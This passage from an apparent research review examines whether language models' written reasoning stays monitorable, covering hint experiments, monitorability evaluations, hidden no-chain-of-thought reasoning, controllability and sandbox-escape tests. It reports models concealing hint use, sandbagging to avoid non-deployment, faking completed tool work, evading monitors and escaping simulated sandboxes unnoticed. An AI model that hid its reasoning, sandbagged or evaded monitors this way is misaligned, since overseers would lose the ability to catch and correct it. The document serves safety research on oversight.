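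Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that failed the hint test, replaces each with three dots, and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the chain affected the answer, rather than whether it disclosed the hint. A chain may pass one test and fail the other, so passing the causal test is not enough for an overseer who wants to know why a model favoured one applicant.

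A more practical worry was that these tests would stop working on newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly ever, which left few cases to score. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputed that the tests had stopped working, and later results from newer models support it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave each of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 60 graduate-level science questions that it could normally answer, and planted a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. All eleven models chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured silent use as the rate at which a model chose that answer without acknowledging the hint, minus the rate at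 which it chose the same answer with no hint present. The result was 3 percentage points for two open-weight models and 38 for GPT-5.5.

Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but concealed them only moderately, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and concealed them most. So teaching a model to ignore hints would not necessarily make it more likely to disclose the ones it still follows.

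### When the task needs written work

The main objection to these results is that the hints were too easy. A model can copy an answer from a tag without any reasoning, so it doesn't need to write anything down. But it would have to work out a harmful plan with many steps in its written reasoning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the best-known version of this argument in August 2025. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and varied how much work it took to use the clue. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. Emmons and colleagues had argued the same in July, using Google's Gemini models. Their hint was a rule from which the model had to calculate the answer, rather than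 the answer itself. Models followed this hint little more often than chance, and often wrote about it when they did.

Dhoot and colleagues mainly set out to test whether this held for other companies' models, and it largely did. With hints that needed calculation, silent use fell close to zero for most of the eleven models. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always said so. A model might ignore a hard hint because it can't decode it, or because it is less inclined to use a planted answer when it has to reason about it openly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first would stop a model that was strongly disposed to use the hint.

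They also measured how much each model depended on its written reasoning by subtracting its accuracy at decoding a hint without writing from its accuracy with writing. This gap varied widely between models, so a developer can't assume that one model's result applies to another. For multiplying large numbers, most of the models depended heavily on the text, GPT-5.5 depended on it partly (a gap of 0.44 to 0.56), and Claude Opus 4.8 barely depended on it (0.12 at most).

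Surprisingly, models tended to mention the hint even when they could have decoded it silently. Unacknowledged use was at most 30% for every combination of model and type of hard hint. This is encouraging, but nothing forced the models to mention the hint, and they might stop if training rewarded them for leaving it out.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more serious gap in the reply. A model may need to write out reasoning to reach an answer, but not to process the influence that an overseer cares about. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient from laboratory values in unfamiliar units. It needs to write out the conversions, but it can take the patient's age into account in a single pass at the end, without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

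To test for this, they removed one attribute at a time from difficult cases and compared the answers. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 40% of the time when the attribute is present and 30% when it is missing. The attribute must then have influenced at least (40 − 30) / 40, or 25%, of the correct answers. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without written reasoning, which rules out the possibility that it had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning.

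In one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences almost never appeared in the chains of thought. Bürger and colleagues tested four models from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the rates may differ for the largest systems. The finding matters particularly in medicine, where many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model.

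The reply therefore holds only in a narrower form. Written reasoning is good evidence about activities that take many steps of thought, such as planning a sabotage or decoding a complicated message. Bürger and colleagues also expect this, unless the model has learned to disguise its text. But it is poor evidence about a quick influence on a long piece of work, such as a prejudice, a wish to please or a preference for one supplier. Both points apply to the proposed designs. A component that calls a language model to assess a loan application will probably have to write out its arithmetic, but it probably won't have to reveal a bias that affected the assessment.

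### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Hint experiments cover only one kind of behaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises them, and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes them in detail. They measure monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the first one's output.

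Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is incomplete, but any competent reader can follow it. Monitorability also depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

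The evaluations come in three types:

- **Intervention.** The experimenters change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer. In one case they add a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In another, they take a dispute from an internet forum and tell the model that the user is the person it is judging.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of them in its reasoning. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, experts listed three routes, such as using the Lorentz factor from relativity.
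- **Outcome-property.** The experimenters can tell from the result what the model must have done. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

Process evaluations are the closest to what a builder of a CoEm would need, because the builder also has a list of acceptable routes (the steps in the design) and wants to know whether the system took one of them. These evaluations would have the same weakness here, since a right answer might come from a route that no expert had thought of.

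#### The score

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate, the share of real cases it flags, by its true negative rate, the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and doesn't flag 95% of the innocent ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Plain accuracy would be a bad substitute for the product. If a model cheats in 5% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its product is 0. The product also doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, which makes comparisons between models fairer. However, it doesn't show how many false alarms someone would have to deal with. In 100,000 runs with 100 real cases, the monitor that scores 0.76 would catch 80 of the cases and raise 4,995 false alarms. Guan and colleagues expect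 fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in their tests, but they did not calibrate the monitors to check.

Two of the evaluation types need a modified score. In process evaluations, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model took a wrong approach, since it may just have made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore count only the true positive rate there.

A deeper difficulty with intervention evaluations is that they establish only the minimum share of answers that the intervention caused. Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it picks option D 25% of the time. With a hint pointing to D, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in 85% of runs. The hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers, but the experimenter sees only the rise from 25% to 85% and can be sure that the hint caused only 60 of them. Guan and colleagues give full marks for sensitivity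 to a monitor that flags at least this minimum share. A monitor could therefore flag 60 of every 85 D answers, miss a quarter of those the hint caused, and still get full marks.

Other metrics have this problem too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that nobody can generally identify which individual answers an intervention caused, because that would require knowing what the same run would have produced without it. Experimenters can reduce the uncertainty by choosing tasks on which the model rarely gives the target answer without the intervention.

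#### How monitorable the models were

Guan and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, they found most of the models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores on its written reasoning, though an OpenAI monitor may be better at reading OpenAI models' reasoning. They left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series because outsiders get only summaries of those models' reasoning. The summaries may also affect Dhoot and colleagues' figures for models in those series, since they could omit a hint that the full text had mentioned.

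In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. This is probably the study's strongest evidence for the proposed designs, because it measures how much readable steps help a monitor.

The failures fit the narrower reply. Monitors caught nearly all the misbehaviour in the outcome-property tests except in one set. In that set, the tools a model needed had stopped working and it pretended to have done the job, a lie that takes no planning. Scores were also very low on the forum disputes, where the model only had to lean towards the user's side.

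Longer chains of reasoning were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did little to reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues followed, early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability scores rose at first in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. These are only two runs, both from OpenAI, which tries not to reward or punish the content of the reasoning directly. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

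A statistical mistake made the o3 run seem to become harder to monitor in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was penalised for missing behaviour that wasn't there. With only 30 answers per condition, random variation makes about half of all useless interventions look slightly effective, and the original method kept all of those. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the answers to decide whether an intervention had worked and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under the new rule, there were too few valid cases after about step 600 to report a score.

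They also checked that the evaluations could detect a real loss. A model rewarded for hiding its reasoning in general scored far lower. But when they rewarded another model only for avoiding three specific topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline. A developer that ran only a few of the evaluations could easily have missed that decline.

#### Later results with the same tests

Other developers soon began using the tests, most of which OpenAI released publicly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared an ordinary Gemma model with one that generates text by a different method, and found the two about equally easy to monitor, though the second wrote shorter chains of thought. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tasks. But scores from different studies are hard to compare,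 even when they have the same name. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for example, used a much weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-32B, and treated monitorability as a property of the evaluated model alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has the newest frontier results, reports that Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Much of the gap came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, and it narrowed when both models wrote at length. The gap remained on the test that included a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The guess shifted Astra's diagnoses, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as people often do when they explain their choices. Astra's final answers did cite the guess more often than Sol's, but a monitor that saw everything still did worse on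 Astra overall.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. The reassuring results of 2025 applied to the models of that year. Those results and the decline in monitorability since then provide little evidence about a system whose builders deliberately keep its components small.

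### Paying for a smaller model that reasons longer

OpenAI's tests give some direct support for keeping components small. Guan and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the largest using about 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. This let them compare a large model that wrote little with a small one that wrote a lot but solved about the same share of problems.

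When a smaller and a larger model were equally capable, the smaller one was often easier to monitor. The larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A developer that plans to run a large model at low reasoning effort could instead run a smaller one at high effort and get about the same results, with more written reasoning to monitor.

Switching to the small model takes more computing power. If, for illustration, the small model costs a tenth as much per token but has to write thirty times as many tokens, the switch triples the bill. The developer could instead have spent the same money letting the large model think for longer, which would have made it somewhat more capable. OpenAI calls this lost capability a "monitorability tax" and describes it as small.

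This is a measured example of lost capability, and the size of the loss affects whether anyone would adopt a legible design. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the rest. The tasks resembled those in training, and the comparison left out waiting time, which could matter more than money to a customer who wants an answer in seconds. A developer also couldn't make this trade for work that only the largest models can do.

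Questioning the model after it answers takes less compute, because the operator generates extra text only for cases that look worth investigating. Guan and colleagues asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used the hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote in response. Monitoring improved, especially for models that had written little the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the reasoning.

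### When a model has a reason to mislead

In most of these experiments, the model gains nothing by hiding that it followed a hint, such as a professor's suggestion, so its omissions probably resemble inattention more than deceit. Mentioning the hint doesn't hurt the model either, so a model that does so might still not mention a plan that its developers would stop if they knew about it.

The sandbagging test comes closer. The experimenters told the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of a dangerous subject. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would choose option C because C was wrong. It had a reason to fool whoever graded its answers, but not necessarily whoever read its reasoning.

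Experimenters can instruct a model to hide what it is doing, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when given such instructions. Such tests measure a model's ability to evade monitors but not how often it would do so for its own purposes, and researchers can't plant such a purpose as easily as they can plant a hint.

Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve this, because a model that is always open about its reasons and one that is open only when it suspects a test would produce the same transcripts in the laboratory. OpenAI lists models' growing awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its tests. Better behaviour causes a different problem, because researchers can't test whether a monitor detects cheating if the model never cheats. DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the one public outcome-property test that its developers ran, so they had nothing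 to score. Researchers can use harmless tasks instead, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well these predict the detection of real misconduct.

How much this uncertainty matters for a system built from readable steps depends on what information its components have. A small model that only converts laboratory units has little incentive to mislead anyone and no information about the wider task that would help it do so, so the existing tests cover most of what could go wrong. A general-purpose model is in nearly the same position as an ordinary chatbot if it receives the whole case, recommends what to do next, and has information that a monitor will read its output. Hint experiments reveal equally little about what either would deliberately conceal.

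## Measurements of reasoning that models do without writing it down

Researchers use two measurements of how much a model could conceal, because it is hard to find out what it would choose to conceal. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing a chain of thought, often given as the time a person would need. Controllability is how well the model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains, and low values are reassuring. Both have risen quickly in 2026, especially in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

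### Human minutes as a unit

A test of no-CoT capability starts with a set of problems and an estimate of how long a person would take to solve each. The experimenters tell the model to answer immediately, check that it wrote no reasoning before its answer, and grade the answers. Accuracy usually falls on problems that would take a person longer. The experimenters fit a curve to this decline and report the model's 50% time horizon, which is the estimated human solving time at which the model succeeds on half the problems.

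Earlier in 2026, researchers published a suite of such tests called Think Fast. They ran Astra on it in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the results. The suite has 37 sets of problems, including school exams, chess puzzles and programming tasks. In 31 of them, the model answers with a single token. In the other six, it writes a longer answer, such as a program, but still without writing out its reasoning first.

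The fitted curve amounts to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the rate is 50%. In the fit that the researchers preferred, Astra had an *h* of about 19 minutes and a *k* of about 0.55, which is a gentle slope. On this curve, Astra succeeds four times out of five only on problems that take a person a minute and a half, but it still solves about a third of those that take an hour.

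A time horizon is therefore an average, but the claim that a design is complete requires a maximum. An overseer wants to know the hardest problem a component could solve without writing down its reasoning, even if it would succeed only one time in twenty.

The averages also conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | GPT-5.5 score | Astra score | Astra's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
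| Detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 1.5 hours |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 15 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 4.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 2.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 37 seconds |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 32 seconds |

Detecting sabotage probably takes people a long time because there is so much to read, but a transformer reads the whole record in parallel. Solving a KenKen takes a chain of deductions, each building on the last, and Astra's horizon on these puzzles is half a minute. This fits the theory's distinction between serial and parallel work. A builder who wanted to know what a component could do without writing down its reasoning would need a figure for each kind of work.

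### The estimates for Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its own measurements on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The figure was at most about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

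The Think Fast researchers estimated that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour. GPT-5.5 had scored 3 minutes, though with a margin of error from under a minute to about an hour. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their new estimate is right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may have passed 30 minutes as well.

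There is good reason to doubt the exact numbers, partly because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 problem sets, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and a curve can't show where a model starts to fail if it hardly fails. Using only the real single-token tasks, the researchers got a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. They then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours and assumed Astra would get every one wrong, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

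One reader objected that the data did not support this assumption. The researchers replied that the curve was uninformative without it, and that a model that does badly on short Sudoku and KenKen puzzles would surely fail some very long ones. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. When they instead dropped every problem set on which Astra's results hardly varied, the estimate was 9 minutes, which they think is probably too low.

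An appendix to the estimate gives a much lower figure. Sixteen of the problem sets each gave a usable horizon, and the median of those is only two or three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall result. This median understates Astra's improvement because it leaves out the problem sets that Astra has mastered. On raw accuracy, Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and it averaged 19.5 percentage points higher over the whole suite.

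Contamination is another worry, because a model may remember answers instead of working them out if the test problems or close relatives of them were in its training data. AISI raised this possibility about its first estimate for Astra, about 30 minutes on maths, and OpenAI included the warning in the Astra system card in September. AISI had also had little time for testing. The Think Fast result agrees with AISI's, but its problem sets are public too, so leaked problems could have inflated both. Memory is probably a poorer explanation for Astra's gains on tasks that depend on serial reasoning. For example, Astra made no mistakes following chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

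The estimates could also be too low. Think Fast used a new prompt that made Astra better at answering without reasoning, and someone may yet find a better one. A model could also secretly try to do badly on a test, and OpenAI concluded in the system card that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. Any safety limit based on these measurements therefore depends on the model having tried its best.

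Readers of the estimate disagreed about how dangerous 15 minutes of hidden thought would be. One argued that four minutes is more than enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to explore the idea, and that a model on a long task can do this any number of times. Another replied that even an hour isn't enough to plan a serious research project or get past good monitors, but called the trend extremely worrying. The danger depends on whether a model can carry a plan forward from one stretch of hidden thought to the next. A hundred 15-minute stretches add up to 25 hours, but if nothing about the plan appears in the text, the model has to start the serial part of the work again each time.

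The gains extend beyond maths. On 97 open-ended tasks labelled "strategic scheming", Astra scored 85% without a chain of thought and GPT-5.5 scored 36%.

### Text that carries no information

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a model's reasoning with dots didn't help it at all, but meaningless text sometimes helps Astra. Think Fast added a row of numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question and again made the model answer at once. With 500 numbers, its score rose by about 12 percentage points from 77% on competition maths, and by about 4 points on graduate-level science questions. On one set of scheming problems, however, a row of just ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

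The likely explanation is that each extra token gives the network another place to do calculations in parallel. The ceiling from He and colleagues still applies, because filler cannot lengthen the chain of serial steps. But in a system built from readable steps, a component's capacity for hidden work would then depend partly on how much text it receives. A builder who measured a component on short questions and then gave it forty-page documents could underestimate how much hidden work it can do.

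### Control over the written reasoning

A model that can solve a problem silently may still write about it, as most of the models in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments did. Controllability is meant to measure whether a model could leave something out if it had a reason to.

In March 2026 the evidence looked good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem, such as a science question or a software repair, with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought that complied. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway.

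Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also used software to find prompts that raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, and all of them did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on maths cut controllability more than tenfold. In March, it was reasonable to conclude from these results that more training and longer reasoning would keep the problem small.

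Six months later, OpenAI reported very different numbers in the Astra system card:

| Source | Model | Length of reasoning | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March study | 13 models | All lengths | 0.1% to 15.4% |
| Astra system card | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| Astra system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| Astra system card | GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

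The March figures cover reasoning of every length, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others, which come from fairly short chains that are easier to control. The last three rows, which are comparable with each other, show a rise from under 2% to over 60% in three models. They may understate the change, because Astra tends to write shorter chains than Sol.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in March that they did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low in more capable models. They proposed tracking it as an early warning, and this worked, since the rise is visible in the company's published figures. But an early warning is much less useful than an explanation, which would let researchers say what would end the property. Without one, they have to keep checking and hope to notice a change in time. A limit on opaque serial depth is better in this respect, because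 only a change of architecture can alter it.

Low controllability is an unexplained regularity, which Conjecture called "Magic". The rule that a CoEm's builders record all the Magic in the system should also cover every unexplained regularity in their argument that the system is safe. If the argument relies on a component never having been able to disguise its reasoning, they should expect that part of it to fail without warning when they replace the component with a newer model.

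Some models can now keep particular content out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggle to sustain it when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly instructed to do this, and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needs to write down. It gave the model maths problems to solve while doing another task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw everything and was looking for irrelevant maths caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't disguise complicated reasoning as innocent text, so the misconduct it could conceal is largely limited to what it can do without a chain of thought.

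This is encouraging, but the limit is less strict than it sounds. The monitor knew what kind of thing to look for. Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis tests also showed that a model can write out the long part of a job and still leave out something that influenced the result. Its no-CoT horizon on the whole problem would then greatly understate how long a task it could complete while hiding that influence.

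### Falling back on actions

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers can still look at what a system does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts such evidence as part of monitorability. AISI tested this fallback by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning.

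In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

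Models' awareness of evaluations also complicates these results. In one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 also reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline is not limited to OpenAI. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of these trends reversing by themselves.

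A system made of separate steps has some advantage here, because a component that can only return a number to the next step has few actions in which it could hide anything, while an agent with a command line has thousands. But the advantage comes from restricting what the component can do, and builders could restrict an opaque component in the same way.

### What drives the two measurements up

OpenAI found in November 2026 that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers base their forecast of declining monitorability on these findings, though they call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability.

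They measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average prediction error. An average error of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. An error of 1.1 gives a perplexity of about 3.

Lower perplexity should go with more hidden reasoning. During pretraining, a network predicts each token in one pass, though human writers often think between one word and the next. A network that can do a calculation within that pass can better predict the result, and one that can solve a detective story can better predict the culprit's name at the end. Pretraining therefore rewards no-CoT reasoning directly, even if no developer wants it.

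In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) collected evidence that hidden reasoning increases as perplexity falls, and asked all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models doesn't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other changes between generations, such as size. Still, if the relationship is even roughly causal, care in later training is less likely to keep written reasoning informative. Developers pursue lower perplexity because it improves nearly everything a model does, and they would have to give up some of that improvement to limit hidden reasoning.

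The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because in March OpenAI found that such training reduced controllability. Both results may be right. The March experiment trained a small model on maths alone, which rewards whatever text leads to correct answers. Training on a wider range of tasks may reward following instructions closely, and the habit could spread from the model's answers to its reasoning. Training on text written by other models might have a similar effect if those models were already good at following instructions. These are guesses, and OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card that it was still trying to understand the increase in controllability and find out whether future training could undo it.

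### The dispute over recurrent depth

Architecture is the most contested of the causes, because of a design called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, which passes the model's internal state through some layers several times before writing the next token. If a 60-layer network runs its middle 20 layers three times instead of once, each token gets 100 layers of serial computation from 60 layers of weights. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the design is commercially attractive because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The drawback is that the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

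Two days before OpenAI released Astra, a leading commercial product, the news site *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the company had used recurrent depth in it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Meta's Coconut, which replaces written steps with internal vectors, had already gone much further in 2024, but it was a research experiment.

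Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrence, and reads the reply as an argument that it had done so cautiously. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the story and says Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. It attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability in general.

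A factor of two in depth rules out the extreme case, in which a model thinks for thousands of steps without writing anything down, but the extra depth may still have mattered. In He and colleagues' rotation puzzle, each doubling of the layers let a small network follow a sequence nearly four times as long, and Astra's largest gains were on tasks that need serial reasoning. Pachocki's comparison is also with GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much depth changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, where the rise in no-CoT capability that needs explaining happened.

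The size of the jump gives some support to the sceptics. If Astra were simply a more capable model, its hidden reasoning should roughly follow the earlier trend, but the Think Fast forecast suggests that it is well above it. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, reports that on one benchmark Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models' perplexity and no-CoT capability. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own line, which makes Astra look closer to the trend. These numbers need checking against the original analysis. Even if they are correct, they show only that something besides perplexity changed, which could be recurrent depth, the training data or contaminated tests.

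OpenAI could largely settle the matter by training two models to the same perplexity, one with repeated layers and one without, and publishing what each can solve without writing out its reasoning. Some researchers would object to the design whatever the result. They think no company should deliberately weaken the written record, because others will follow. Pachocki's position is awkward. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki helped write the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI did report the decline in Astra's monitorability, and Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

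### Whether small components would escape the trend

CoEm and Ought's designs don't need a model like Astra at every step. A builder could use small models with narrow jobs, and much of the evidence suggests that these would leave less of their reasoning hidden. A small model usually has a higher perplexity than a similarly trained large one, so it should be able to do less reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's March study found lower controllability in smaller models, and Guan and colleagues found that a small model reasoning at length is often easier to monitor than an equally capable large one. A builder can also choose not to use recurrent depth.

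Other findings point the other way. Models lose control over their reasoning as it gets longer, so a component that performs one narrow step and writes very little would work in the conditions where control is easiest. Developers also commonly train small models on text written by large ones, which OpenAI found can raise controllability. And small models keep improving. If better data and training methods lower their perplexity, a component that can manage 30 seconds of hidden work today may have a successor of the same size and price that manages several minutes. The builder would have strong commercial reasons to switch to it.

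A small component may also have far more hidden capacity than its job requires. A person takes perhaps ten seconds to convert laboratory units, so a component with a three-minute horizon has 18 times the hidden capacity that job needs. This ratio is probably more informative for a safety case than the horizon alone. A builder can lower it by choosing a weaker model or, for a job this simple, by replacing the model with ordinary code.

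To find out whether a design is an exception to the trend, its builders would have to test each component as it will run in use, with inputs of realistic length and only the output it is allowed. They would need problems well beyond the component's limit, to avoid the saturation that spoiled the Astra estimates, and would have to report both where success falls to half and where it becomes rare. Outside testers should try to raise the result with better prompts and further training. The assembled system should then be tested with its components given a secondary goal that requires more serial reasoning than any one of them can do unseen, so that they can reach it only by passing information along in the text.

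Repeating these tests with each new generation of small models would show whether the low figures last. Small components offer real protection if models cheap enough to serve as components in 2028 still have horizons under a minute. If those models have reached three minutes, as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, the design is following the same trend a couple of years behind.

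## Training experiments: what optimisation does to readable reasoning

Someone who builds a system from small, readable components will eventually want it to perform better, and the easiest way to improve it is usually more training. CoEm and Ought's design both forbid training the whole system on its final results. This rule probably reduces performance, so builders need a good reason to keep it. Experiments, mostly on small models, now give some idea of how different kinds of training affect readable reasoning.

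### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Suppose a model solves a word problem in five lines and makes a mistake in the fourth. Under outcome supervision, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and if they differ, training makes all five lines less likely. Under process supervision, a person or another model judges each line, so training can encourage the first three lines and discourage the fourth.

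Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used school maths problems and a model with 70 billion weights. For the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they trained it on those that reached the right answer. For the process version, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. The outcome and process versions got about the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3% respectively). But among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome version's and 11.4% of the process version's.

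In one of these solutions, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model calculated that he uses six masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still got the right total for two days. Its training did nothing to discourage nonsensical steps like this. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The outcome version's rate of faulty steps is 7.9% if both raters must find the fault and 31.7% if only one must.

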